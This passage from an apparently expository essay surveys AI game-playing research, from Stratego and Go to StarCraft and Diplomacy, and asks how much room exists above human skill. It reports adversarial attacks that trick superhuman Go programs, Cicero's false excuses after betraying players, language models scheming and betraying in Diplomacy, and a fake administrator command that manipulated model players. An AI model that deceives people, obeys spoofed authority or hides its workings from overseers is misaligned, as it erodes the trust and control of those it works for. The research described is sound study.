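When information is hidden, a strategy learned this way tends to keep swinging from one extreme to another. Poker programs usually deal with this by averaging, but Ataraxos damps the swings instead. Its training penalizes it for straying too far from random play and limits how much its strategy can change in one step. The penalty and the steps both start large and shrink during training. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast but then lost its randomness, stopped learning, and often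 became easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly left the program weak.

A third network, the belief network, learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on Ataraxos's practice games, where the identity of every piece is known. It guesses the hidden pieces one after another based on what one player can see, including which pieces have moved and which have avoided a fight. It can repeat this to produce as many plausible arrangements as the program needs.

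In a real game, Ataraxos searches before each move:

1. It draws a sample of possible arrangements from the belief network.
2. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements and plays on for up to 40 moves, choosing the moves for both sides.
3. It averages its estimates of the positions it reaches, to find out how good each candidate is.
4. It adjusts its strategy by one more training step, for this decision only, and picks a move at random using the adjusted probabilities.

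All this takes about 1.3 seconds. Search made the program about 120 Elo points stronger than the move network alone. When the researchers replaced the learned guesses with the assumption that the opponent had arranged and moved pieces at random, the gain was only about 50 points.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. The games were spread over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

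Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Its effective win rate was 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Twenty games is a small sample, so the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about 170 to 600 points, assuming the games were independent. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos also played 40 games against attendees and won 38.

Top Stratego players were getting close results mainly because they were about equally good. Max Roelofs, three times the runner-up at the world championship, had described margins among the best players as razor thin because nobody can avoid taking risks. But Ataraxos had to take those risks too, and it still averaged 85%. If luck works like a coin toss, that average is possible only if luck decides no more than 30% of games. The players had mistaken their close results for a property of the game, as someone might have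 done in chess before computers.

Luck matters more in Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Before the belief network was ready, Ataraxos played 50 games without search against each of three leading Barrage players. It scored 62%, 74% and, against Niemeijer, 55%, which is close enough to even that luck could explain it. With search, it scored 67% in another 50 games against Niemeijer, even though he had already had 50 games to study its play. That is a lead of about 120 points, less than half its lead in the full game. The smaller lead could be due to the greater luck in Barrage or to Niemeijer playing it closer to perfectly, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

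Players who watched Ataraxos noticed that it often put its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and placed strong pieces near the front. It tried some bluffs that people consider far too risky, but used others less often than people do. It also seemed uncannily lucky, as if it always had the right piece in the right place. In a noisy game, people may mistake a much stronger opponent's skill for luck, which makes it harder for them to recognise how much room there is above them.

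### DeepNash and the cost of a good strategy

An earlier Stratego program, DeepMind's DeepNash, was weaker than the top players. DeepMind published it in 2022, after training it for two to three months on 1,024 nodes of specialised processors. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games (84%) on a Stratego website, almost the same rate as Ataraxos later scored against Niemeijer, but most strong players had already left that site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine. It lost to Niemeijer and to most of the other highly ranked players it met.

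This account of DeepNash comes from the team behind a rival program. They asked DeepMind for a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

As of 2023, a large and expensive effort had failed to get past human level at Stratego. Two years later, a program that cost less than $8,000 to train easily surpassed that level. It used about a thirtieth as many practice games as DeepNash, and unlike DeepNash it could search during play. The earlier effort had been held back by its method rather than by a limit on how well anyone could play. Failed attempts to outdo human experts, even well-funded ones, are therefore weak evidence that the experts are close to the best possible play.

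The low cost also depended on a simulator that can perform millions of board updates a second. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work for other strategic problems where people can build fast, accurate simulators. Such simulators would be hard to build for war or politics, where nobody knows all the rules, and a program trained on a simulator that is wrong about people would learn the wrong lessons.

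### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro gets its strength in Fog of War chess almost entirely from calculation during the game, and it ran on an ordinary desktop computer when it played humans. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen and draws a few hundred of them at random. It then builds a small game of possible continuations from these positions, computes an approximate equilibrium with a form of regret minimization, looks further ahead where that seems useful, and repeats until time runs out. It evaluates positions with the chess program Stockfish, which treats them as if both players could see the whole board.

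Obscuro ignores positions that matter only after several steps of reasoning about what each player thinks the other knows. This shortcut could lead to bad decisions in theory, but it has worked well in practice. The program also randomizes among at most three moves, and only when its strategy looks safe. With these limits, it played about 150 Elo points better than a version that randomized more freely. Strong play has to be partly random, but a program that only approximates the right probabilities can easily be too random.

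Obscuro won 97 games and lost three against players rated 1450 to 2006 on Chess.com. It then played 20 games over two days against the top-ranked player, who was rated 2318 and could study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro won 16 and lost four. An 80% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points, but with so few games the true lead could be anywhere from about 45 to 490.

Most of those 20 games ended after one side lost valuable pieces because it couldn't see the danger. Zhang and Sandholm argue that even good players can't avoid such losses, since a player who never risked them would be too cautious. To a spectator, though, the losses would look like either bad play or bad luck. Better players take the same kinds of risk but lose pieces less often, and they push their opponents into riskier positions.

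### What more thinking time buys

Zhang and Sandholm also measured how much better Obscuro plays with more time per move. They played Obscuro against itself in eight matches, giving one side twice as much time as the other. Each match lasted 10,000 games, enough to measure small differences.

| Time per move | Doublings | Score of the slower version | Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 to 1/2 second | 3 | about 56.5% | about 45 |
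| 1/2 to 2 seconds | 2 | about 54% | about 27 |
| 2 to 16 seconds | 3 | about 52% | about 16 |

More thinking time brings clearly diminishing returns. The first doubling adds a sixteenth of a second and gains about 45 points, while the last adds eight seconds and gains about 16. If the gains can be added together, all eight doublings gain about 240 points for 256 times as much thinking. That gain happens to equal Obscuro's lead over the top-ranked human.

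The figures support the sceptics in that a mind that did the same thing as a rival, only faster, would need an enormous speed advantage to win most of its games. But the gain per doubling stopped shrinking over the last three doublings, so the tests don't show a ceiling.

Better methods brought much larger gains than more time. Zhang and Sandholm tested Obscuro against a weakened version that replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a crude formula counting pieces and visible squares. The full version scored 82%, a lead of about 260 rating points, which is about as much as it would gain from 256 times the thinking time. It also scored 85% against their 2021 program, a lead of about 300 points. Diminishing returns from one kind of effort show the limit of a particular method, and other methods may go well beyond it.

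### Can people exploit superhuman programs?

A program can have a high win rate against the best human and still have serious weaknesses. The proper test is exploitability, but both games are much too large for anyone to calculate it exactly. Researchers can instead train a second program to look for weaknesses, as they have done in the board game Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings, by tricking it into serious blunders rather than by playing generally strong Go. The best-known trick involves a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. It also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against, and human experts could learn to use it without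 a computer's help.

The weakness has been hard to remove. Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its practice games from positions based on the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers could still beat the resulting networks. One won 91% of its games with a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. That trick worked less well when KataGo had more time to search.

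In ordinary play the gap between people and Go programs remains very large. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo two games to one in a three-game match. He had a two-stone head start because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). He began the deciding game about 18 points ahead and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to a Chinese news report (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). Even so, few people in the Go world had expected him to win the match.

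A person who loses badly to a program in normal play can still beat it by knowing the right trick. This gives some hope to people facing a more capable AI system, but the attackers in Go had advantages that people might lack in a real conflict. They could practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, losing did them no harm, and their target did not learn from its defeats during the attack. An AI system that kept its workings secret or changed its strategy after a loss would be harder to exploit. A program with such weaknesses must also be far from perfect, so there is more room above human level than KataGo's results suggest.

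Ataraxos and Obscuro have passed only light tests of this kind. Niemeijer looked for weaknesses in Ataraxos over 20 games of Stratego and 100 of Barrage, far fewer than an automated attacker would play. Ataraxos guesses hidden pieces from its own playing habits, so an opponent who arranged and moved pieces very differently might mislead it. In one experiment, Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps its search close to its trained strategy. The program became nearly 500 points weaker than the version that played Niemeijer, because its search found moves that worked when it played itself but failed against other opponents.

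## StarCraft II and other real-time strategy games

In Stratego and Fog of War chess, players take turns and start with complete armies. In real-time strategy games, everyone acts at once, and players build their armies while they fight. The best-studied example is StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game with a professional circuit. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources. The player spends these resources on more workers, buildings, soldiers and research, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

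In managing their economy, players must choose between strength now and strength later. A player who spends everything on workers will be rich in five minutes but may not survive an attack in three. The best choice depends on what the opponent is building, so players send out scouts to see it. Poker players can't pay to look at an opponent's cards in this way.

Strategies also tend to beat one another in a cycle. An early attack may beat expansion, expansion may beat heavy defence, and heavy defence beats an early attack.

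### Speed and strategy

A program could win at StarCraft by choosing a better strategy or by carrying out an ordinary one faster and more precisely. It can win a battle with a poorly chosen army if it withdraws every damaged soldier just before that soldier would die. According to *StarCraft II* (2017), people typically make between 30 and 300 actions a minute, and professionals often exceed 500 in bursts.

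Better execution helps in a few real conflicts, such as air combat. But the doubt is mostly about whether there is much room above human skill in decisions that people have days or months to make, where acting faster doesn't help. The relevant evidence therefore comes from matches in which the program can't act much faster than a person.

Speed alone had not been enough in StarCraft either. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) note that some earlier programs made tens of thousands of actions a minute or saw the whole map at once. None had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur.

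### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, which Vinyals and colleagues built at DeepMind, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. It then improved by playing against a league of other programs. As in Stratego, ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving, so the league kept earlier versions as opponents and included "exploiters", which trained to find weaknesses in the main programs. DeepMind (2019) compared the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws rather than trying to beat everybody.

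After 44 days the league held almost 900 versions. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles among the versions that played one of the game's three races, but only about 200 of those cycles consisted entirely of main programs. Strong all-round players rarely formed such cycles among themselves, so it makes sense to ask how good the best player is, even in a game with many counter-strategies.

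In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The conditions favoured the program. It played one race on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. It also did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, and the limits on its speed were loose. Critics objected that the program and its opponents were not playing the same game. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to use a camera.

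DeepMind then tightened the limits on AlphaStar with advice from professional players. The final version could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It reacted with a delay of about a tenth of a second, and decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average about 0.4 seconds later. Like a person, it saw full detail only where it pointed its camera. TLO, who had joined the project, judged its control excellent but not beyond what a human could in theory achieve. Limiting the number of actions still doesn't fully equalise speed, because a program wastes fewer of them than a person does and never misses its target.

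In a smaller training experiment, AlphaStar got worse when the researchers raised the limit on how fast it could act. They suggest that it had spent its training on perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. It also got worse when they lowered the limit, so its strength depended partly on execution.

The final version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public European ladder and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players, which left about 180 people above it. Its rating was 6,275 with its best race, 6,048 with its second and 5,835 with its third, while TLO's was about 6,336. Under the ladder's formula, AlphaStar would beat a player with TLO's rating in about 46%, 31% and 19% of games respectively.

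The ladder was also an easier test in one respect, because opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not prepare for it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined the published recordings and found that AlphaStar rarely scouted well. Grandmasters, the top class of ladder players, beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds gun towers beside the enemy base.

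AlphaStar is therefore good evidence that a machine can reach professional level at human-like speed, but not that it can go further. It does not show that professionals are near the limit either. AlphaStar relied heavily on human games to learn which strategies were worth trying, so it was poorly placed to find ones that people had overlooked. In a simplified experiment, a version trained without human games was nearly 1,400 Elo points weaker.

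### Professionals against a later program

ROA-Star, which Huang and colleagues built at the Chinese company Tencent, has probably come closer than any other program to beating top professionals under speed limits. It averaged fewer than 240 actions a minute, with peaks below 800. The researchers mention no camera restriction, and all the games used one map and one race.

| Professional | World rank with this race | ROA-Star's wins and losses |
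|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3–2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |

ROA-Star won 35 of 65 games, or 54%. Luck could easily explain that lead of about 27 Elo points, so the results don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that the program is superhuman. Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed each played two sets of ten games, with a week between sets to study recordings. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned its habits. Another program, StarCraft Commander, had played at about professional level in 2021, but with no limit on its speed.

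One of their experiments measures the value of a strategic skill separately from speed. They trained two versions of the program for five days each under the same conditions, except that one also learned to predict the opponent's hidden plans and earned rewards for scouting that improved its predictions. Both then played against four opponents, each committed to a single strategy. Against three of them, the version with the extra training had a win rate six to ten percentage points higher. Against the fourth, which attacked with teleporting soldiers, it won 52% of games instead of 22%, a gain of more than 230 Elo points from knowing more about the opponent's plans. A gain that large shows that the original program scouted poorly, so it doesn't tell us how much a professional could still gain from better scouting.

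### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling one hero. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, used five cooperating programs. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, and then played against the public. Vinyals and colleagues write that it defeated 99.4% of online players.

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" lists the advantages OpenAI Five had over a human team. The system played under simplified rules with only some of the game's heroes, relied on hand-written code for certain decisions, and was not confined to a camera view. Its 99.4% win rate in online games is weak evidence of room above the best humans, since most online players are amateurs. Some teams found ways to beat it, a few of them more than once. Its win over the professional team OG is much better evidence of superhuman play, but a single short match can't show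 whether it won through better teamwork and planning or through faster reactions and a wider view.

### Language models

General-purpose language models are still poor at these games. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) gave models a text description of the game and let them issue commands. Most beat the built-in computer opponent at its fifth difficulty level, and specially trained ones were competitive with human players in the Gold league, who are far below professionals.

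In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had newer models play the original StarCraft live. In 171 matches, none got beyond beginner level. The ten best systems took 8 to 26 actions a minute. OpenAI's Codex Astra won all 18 of its games when set to think for a long time, though it lost a few at lower settings. Many models, especially older ones, played as if the game were turn-based and lost their bases while thinking. Another OpenAI model won 72% of its games when set to think for a moderate time and 61% when set to think longer.

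A model can get around its slowness by writing a program to play for it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models one hour to do this. The programs ran at machine speed, so their weaknesses were in design and tactics. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written programs, which puts it about 450 Elo points behind them. Models that practised more against strong opponents during the hour generally scored higher. An hour is very little time for this work, so the result measures how quickly current models can master the game rather than how well it can be played.

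### Generals.io

Generals.io, a much simpler online war game, offers a cleaner comparison. Two players fight on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, each trying to capture the other's base, or "general". They can see only their own squares and the adjacent ones, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each side has. Every half-second, each player can move only one group of soldiers to a neighbouring square, however fast their hands are. Both moves happen at the same time, so neither player can react to the other's.

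In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for this game with plain self-play. It had no human games to imitate, no league of past versions, and no reward except for winning or losing. One network played both sides, starting from random moves. At first it almost never captured a general by chance, so they placed the two generals only a few squares apart and moved them to the normal distance in stages.

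The network also learned from only the quarter of its moves after which its prospects differed most from what it had expected, which cut the computation in each round of training by about half. The deployed version used an average of the network's settings over roughly the last thousand rounds, which made it less likely to forget how to handle older styles of play. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

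The program learned to do something like deducing where the enemy general was. After the armies had met but before it had seen the general, one part of the network focused on the three-by-three block of squares containing the general 32% of the time. Random guessing among the 64 blocks would have been right 1.6% of the time. Straka and colleagues say they don't know whether the program's moves depend on this part of the network.

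The program played on the public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. The researchers also recalculated everyone's ratings from the 173,776 ranked games of that period using six methods, and the program came first under each. The table below shows its results against people. The last two rows include a few later games.

| Human opponents | Wins and losses | Win rate | Elo lead |
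|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 306–40 | 88% | 353 |
| Rated 80–89 | 198–37 | 84% | 291 |
| Rated 90–99 | 263–67 | 80% | 238 |
| Rated 100 or more | 110–48 | 70% | 144 |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 74% | 180 |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64% | 100 |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu are the two highest-rated humans, and the community regards Mithraaaa as the best player in the game's history. The program's lead over Mithraaaa is fairly well established after 256 games, at between about 130 and 230 points. Its lead over shimatetsu could be anywhere from almost nothing to 210. The program did not change during this time, so Mithraaaa had hundreds of games to look for a weakness, but never found one big enough to draw level.

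### How small leads grow

Generals.io also shows how compounding works within a single game. Every 50 turns, each ordinary square a player owns produces one soldier, and those soldiers can take more squares. The map also has neutral castles, which take 40 to 50 soldiers to capture and then produce one soldier every two turns, so a castle replaces those soldiers in 80 to 100 turns. The program's practice games lasted about 730 turns on average, so a castle captured early produced several times as many soldiers as it took to capture, if the player survived the period of weakness after the capture.

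Suppose that small mistakes, none of which looks serious on its own, reduce one player's strength relative to the opponent's by 2% in each 50-turn period. After 14 periods, about one average game, that player has 0.98^14, or about 75%, of the opponent's strength.

Combat makes the gap more decisive. The two armies lose soldiers one for one, so the larger army is left with the difference. An army of 105 soldiers that fights an army of 100 has five left. If both armies first grow to eight times that size, the ratio stays the same, but the winner has 40 soldiers left to attack an undefended base.

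Compounding magnifies luck as well as skill. A player who happens to start near an easily defended castle gets the same growing advantage as one who found a better plan. Skill matters more than luck in a long game because it affects hundreds of decisions, while the map is generated only once. But the map is generated before play begins, so its effects have the longest time to grow.

### Why the program still loses

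The program lost about a quarter of its games against the best human, through either luck or its own imperfect play. Chance enters the game only through the map and the starting positions. Even a perfect player will also lose some games by guessing wrong, as in Fog of War chess.

Its results against other programs help to show how much luck matters. It won 35 of 36 games against Human.exe, the best hand-written program, and zero v3, which had reached the top 25 on the ladder in 2025. It lost the other game when its connection failed. If luck decided a quarter of all games like a coin toss, the program should have lost four or five. Luck that can overturn any difference in skill is therefore probably rare in this game. Less luck is needed to decide games between closer opponents, and some of Mithraaaa's 67 wins must have been decided by it. Playing every map twice with the starting positions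 swapped would show how many wins depended on the map, but not how many depended on lucky guesses.

Imperfect play probably explains much of the rest. The program does not search ahead, although search gave the Stratego program Ataraxos about 120 Elo points. It chose its moves in about 32 thousandths of a second on an ordinary laptop, leaving most of each half-second unused. Averaging the network's settings still gained 32 points at the end of training and took almost no extra computation. Such easy improvements should be hard to find near the limit of possible skill. The 180-point lead over Mithraaaa is therefore more likely a lower bound on the room above human play than an estimate of all of it.

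That room may be specific to hurried decisions, though. The half-second turn equalises how often the players can move but not how fast they can think, and a person with a minute for each move might lose by much less. The game also has less human competition than StarCraft, where professionals have played for tens of millions of dollars in prizes. The best of its few thousand regular players are probably further from perfect play than the best StarCraft professionals would be after the same number of years of practice.

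## Diplomacy: negotiation among seven players

Most of the games covered so far have only two sides, so nobody gains by forming alliances. Wars, elections and markets have many sides, and allies can matter more than good moves. The board game Diplomacy is designed around alliances.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and can build another unit for each centre gained. A player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

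Before each turn the players talk privately, two at a time. They can promise anything, and no promise is binding. Then they all reveal their written orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, even one that belongs to another player. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended region fails unless it has more support than the defence. As a result, players can seldom make progress without help.

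*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as non-stochastic, because it has no dice or cards. Luck comes only from the other players' decisions and from who gets which country.

Most games end without an outright winner. Researchers then usually divide one point among the players in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each one holds. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh of a point, or 14.3%.

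### No strategy is safe against a coalition

As in six-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing in Diplomacy, where the other players can also combine against whoever uses it. Suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote. Any two can split the money and leave the third with nothing, however the third votes. In Diplomacy, even perfect play would not save a player whom all six others attack from the start, because that player has three or four units against at least 18.

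A second problem is that players who want to cooperate have to understand each other's signals, and many different sets of signals would work equally well. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, for a version of the game in which players can't talk. It was superhuman at a two-player variant, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, they tested it with programs that had learned from human games. One human-trained program among six copies of DORA did extremely badly, but one DORA among six human-trained programs did badly too. Each style worked only when most of the other players shared it.

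DORA later played 50 games against people and averaged a score of 13%, slightly below that of an average player. Experts who reviewed its games complained that it attacked too many neighbours at once and assumed people would not attack when attacking was a poor move. It had not learned that people hold grudges, and practice against itself could not have taught it this, however much computing power it had. A program needs information about people to do well among them. Similarly, people should be at a disadvantage in a negotiation where most of the parties are copies of one AI system, because they would be following different conventions from the majority.

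### Diplodocus: staying close to human play

The program Diplodocus also plays without talk, but it combines self-play with a model of how people behave. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, predict that a player will choose action a with a probability proportional to

h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Here h(a) is how often people choose that action in similar positions, Q(a) is its expected score, and λ sets how much weight habit gets relative to that score. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second is worth five percentage points more. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives the better move a probability of 15%. With λ at 0.01, it gives 94%. Diplodocus models its opponents as having a range of λ values but uses a very low value for its own moves, so it can account for human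 habits in others without having to share them.

Sixty-two people played in a tournament of 200 games, each with six people and one program. They knew one player in each game was a program, but not which one.

| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 points |
| Highest-rated human | 13 | 25% | 6 points |
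| Another highly rated human | 57 | 22% | 3 points |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 points |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating. Both were clearly better than the average participant, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish that they were better than the best human players. The higher-ranked version led the human who played 57 games by five points, with a standard error of about five points.

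Better measurements would take a lot of human time. A standard error of four points over 50 games implies that scores have a standard deviation of about 28 points per game. By the formula used for poker, an edge of five points over a known average would take about 125 games to reach two standard errors. Even if each game lasted only two hours, the six human players would spend a combined 1,500 hours playing.

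Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a later program, says in *AI Finds A Way* that Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of the game without communication between players. As Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, took safer territory elsewhere and later reconquered its homeland. Experts found such play hard to judge. Three of them reviewed games without knowing which program was playing. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, though they had seen different games.

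Zijlstra now fights harder for safe territory when under attack, and kept level with the program for a long time in one tournament. Zijlstra suspects that the program's full German opening would raise an experienced player's average, but still won't play it because it can ruin a game that was going well. So some of the room above human play in Diplomacy comes from strategies that people know about but choose not to use. In a contest that happens only once, a higher average with more risk may not be an improvement.

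### How Cicero negotiates

In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program for the full game with talk. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), trained it on about 125,000 online games, including 12.9 million messages from the games with talk. It repeats the following steps whenever it sends or receives a message:

1. It predicts every player's orders. It starts from what people usually do in that position after such a conversation, and then shifts the prediction towards moves that would benefit the player, as Diplodocus does.
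2. It chooses the orders for its own units that do best against those predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has said.
3. For each player it might write to, it forms a joint plan. The plan contains its own intended orders and, among the orders the other player might plausibly give, the ones that would help Cicero most.
4. A language model writes several possible messages that fit the plan.
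5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning a player about an attack.

The adjustment in the first step protects Cicero from manipulation. In one test, a model that only imitated people, playing England, gave a 94% probability to sending its army to Norway. Russia then thanked it for agreeing to go to Belgium, which it had never agreed to do. The model now gave Belgium an 85% probability, because in human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement. Cicero also evaluates how good a move is, so a false message of thanks is not enough to redirect its army.

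The designers made Cicero's messages match what it intended to do at the time, because a player who lies often soon runs out of allies. When it was about to attack someone, the filters tended to reject every honest message, so it stopped writing to that player. According to Zijlstra, it would often apologise on the next turn, falsely claiming not to have seen the player's message in time. The designers had made Cicero honest only about its plans, which did not prevent this excuse, one it had probably learned from human games. Players often forgave it, as long as it did not keep using the same excuse on them.

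### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 and averaged 25.8% of the score, nearly twice an equal one-in-seven share. Its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%, but this is not separate evidence of Cicero's strength, because the other six players in each game split the remaining 74.2%.

Cicero ranked tenth of 83 participants by average score, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. If scores in this league varied as much as Diplodocus's did, the standard error of the nine-point difference between them is about ten points, so either could be the stronger player. The results are good evidence that Cicero was well above the average league player, but they provide no evidence that it was better than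 the best one.

Several conditions probably helped Cicero. The games stopped after eight game-years, and players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. In a supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that a separate machine handled Cicero's conversation with each player, so it could write to all six at once. A person has to take turns, which is a real disadvantage in five minutes, as slow hands are in StarCraft. Players could not see each other's usernames, so nobody could carry a grudge from one game to the next. They also did not know that one of them was a program. In longer games people negotiate in more detail, and Cicero was poorly equipped for this because it considered only how its messages would affect the current turn, not its relationships with other players.

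### Tactics or persuasion?

Cicero's talk did have some effect. Bakhtin and colleagues compared its final orders with those it would have given before any conversation. Talk raised the number of support moves that it and another player successfully coordinated from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players in the same games coordinated 3.5 per game.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Cicero persuades people. In 24 games, two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, which filled the other places. Before each round of talks, every player recorded the orders they were planning. The researchers counted a message as persuasive if it suggested a move that the recipient had not planned but then made. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts to persuade each other.

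Copies of Cicero nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been no better than the people. On average, a copy of Cicero won 20% of the time and a person at most 6%. This large advantage apparently came from better tactics.

The persuasion figures may understate how well Cicero argued. The players knew that there were bots in the game, and by the end they could usually identify them. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, although it broke its commitments less often than people did. They also lied to it more than to each other. Some of its suggestions may have failed because they came from a bot. If so, a more eloquent program might not do better unless it could also hide that it was a bot or earn people's trust.

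In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played only one another. Copies that used messages to coordinate their moves gained about 0.2 more supply centres than they did with random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Copies playing France gained 2.8 more centres than copies playing Russia. Talk between identical programs is a poor guide to talk between people, but the gap between France and Russia shows how much a single game depends on which country a player draws.

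### Language models as diplomats

Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy, but in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), general-purpose language models played the full game without any. Each ranked model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, and models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another.

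The language models did not necessarily play well. Between 6% and 14% of their orders were invalid, and many left units standing still for no reason. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand constant attack, Devstral-Small's win rate as France rose from 30% to 90%. Such a large gain from a change of wording means that the original play was very weak, and the opponents in the ranking played at that same standard.

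The researchers also set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method to use to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. But all the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and people would not obey a fake command.

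Cicero's developers had found a similar problem with artificial opponents. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero's average score was 32% with messages and 14% without. When it sent about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50%, and it did just as well when the messages weren't based on a plan. The programs had learned that players who write often are usually friends. A high score against models may therefore reflect a weakness that people do not have.

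Researchers have also begun to vary the rules. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, in which players earn points each year for holding more supply centres than they have units. Several players can do well at once, so they have less reason to unite against a leader. In *Agent Island* (2026), seven models talk privately and vote one another out, and the eliminated models choose the winner. A model that betrays too many others may lose this final vote. Only models play, so success in this game also doesn't measure strength against people.

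### Can rivals hold back a stronger player?

Experienced Diplomacy players often work together to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. This might seem to leave little room for greater skill to help, since players make more enemies as they do better. Duffy and colleagues observed the same tendency among language models, which usually became less favourable to a player as its army grew.

However, the ceiling is still far above the 26% that Cicero averaged. A player who is stopped at 17 centres scores at least 50%, even if a single rival holds all the others, and 86% if the six rivals share them as equally as possible. To hold a leader to 26%, a coalition would have to act much earlier, before it was obvious who the leader would be.

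Coalitions are also hard to form and maintain, because each member would prefer the others to do the fighting and the leading player can offer any of them a separate deal. A skilled player can exploit these weaknesses or avoid looking dangerous, as Diplodocus did with its German fleets. OpenAI's o3, one of the two strongest models in Duffy and colleagues' ranking, stayed on good terms with the others despite usually having a large army. Its alliances may have held it back, because its lead over the other top model was clear only when neither could talk. The researchers suggest that it was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

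People might unite more readily against a machine. In early tests without talk, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it, but they often couldn't. Cicero's league opponents didn't know a program was playing. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people could usually identify Cicero, but each game had at most four people, facing at least three copies of it. None of these programs has had to play alone against six strong negotiators who knew from the start which player was the machine. None was clearly better at negotiating than the best people, either, so their results can't show how much a far better negotiator would gain.

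## Forecasting world events

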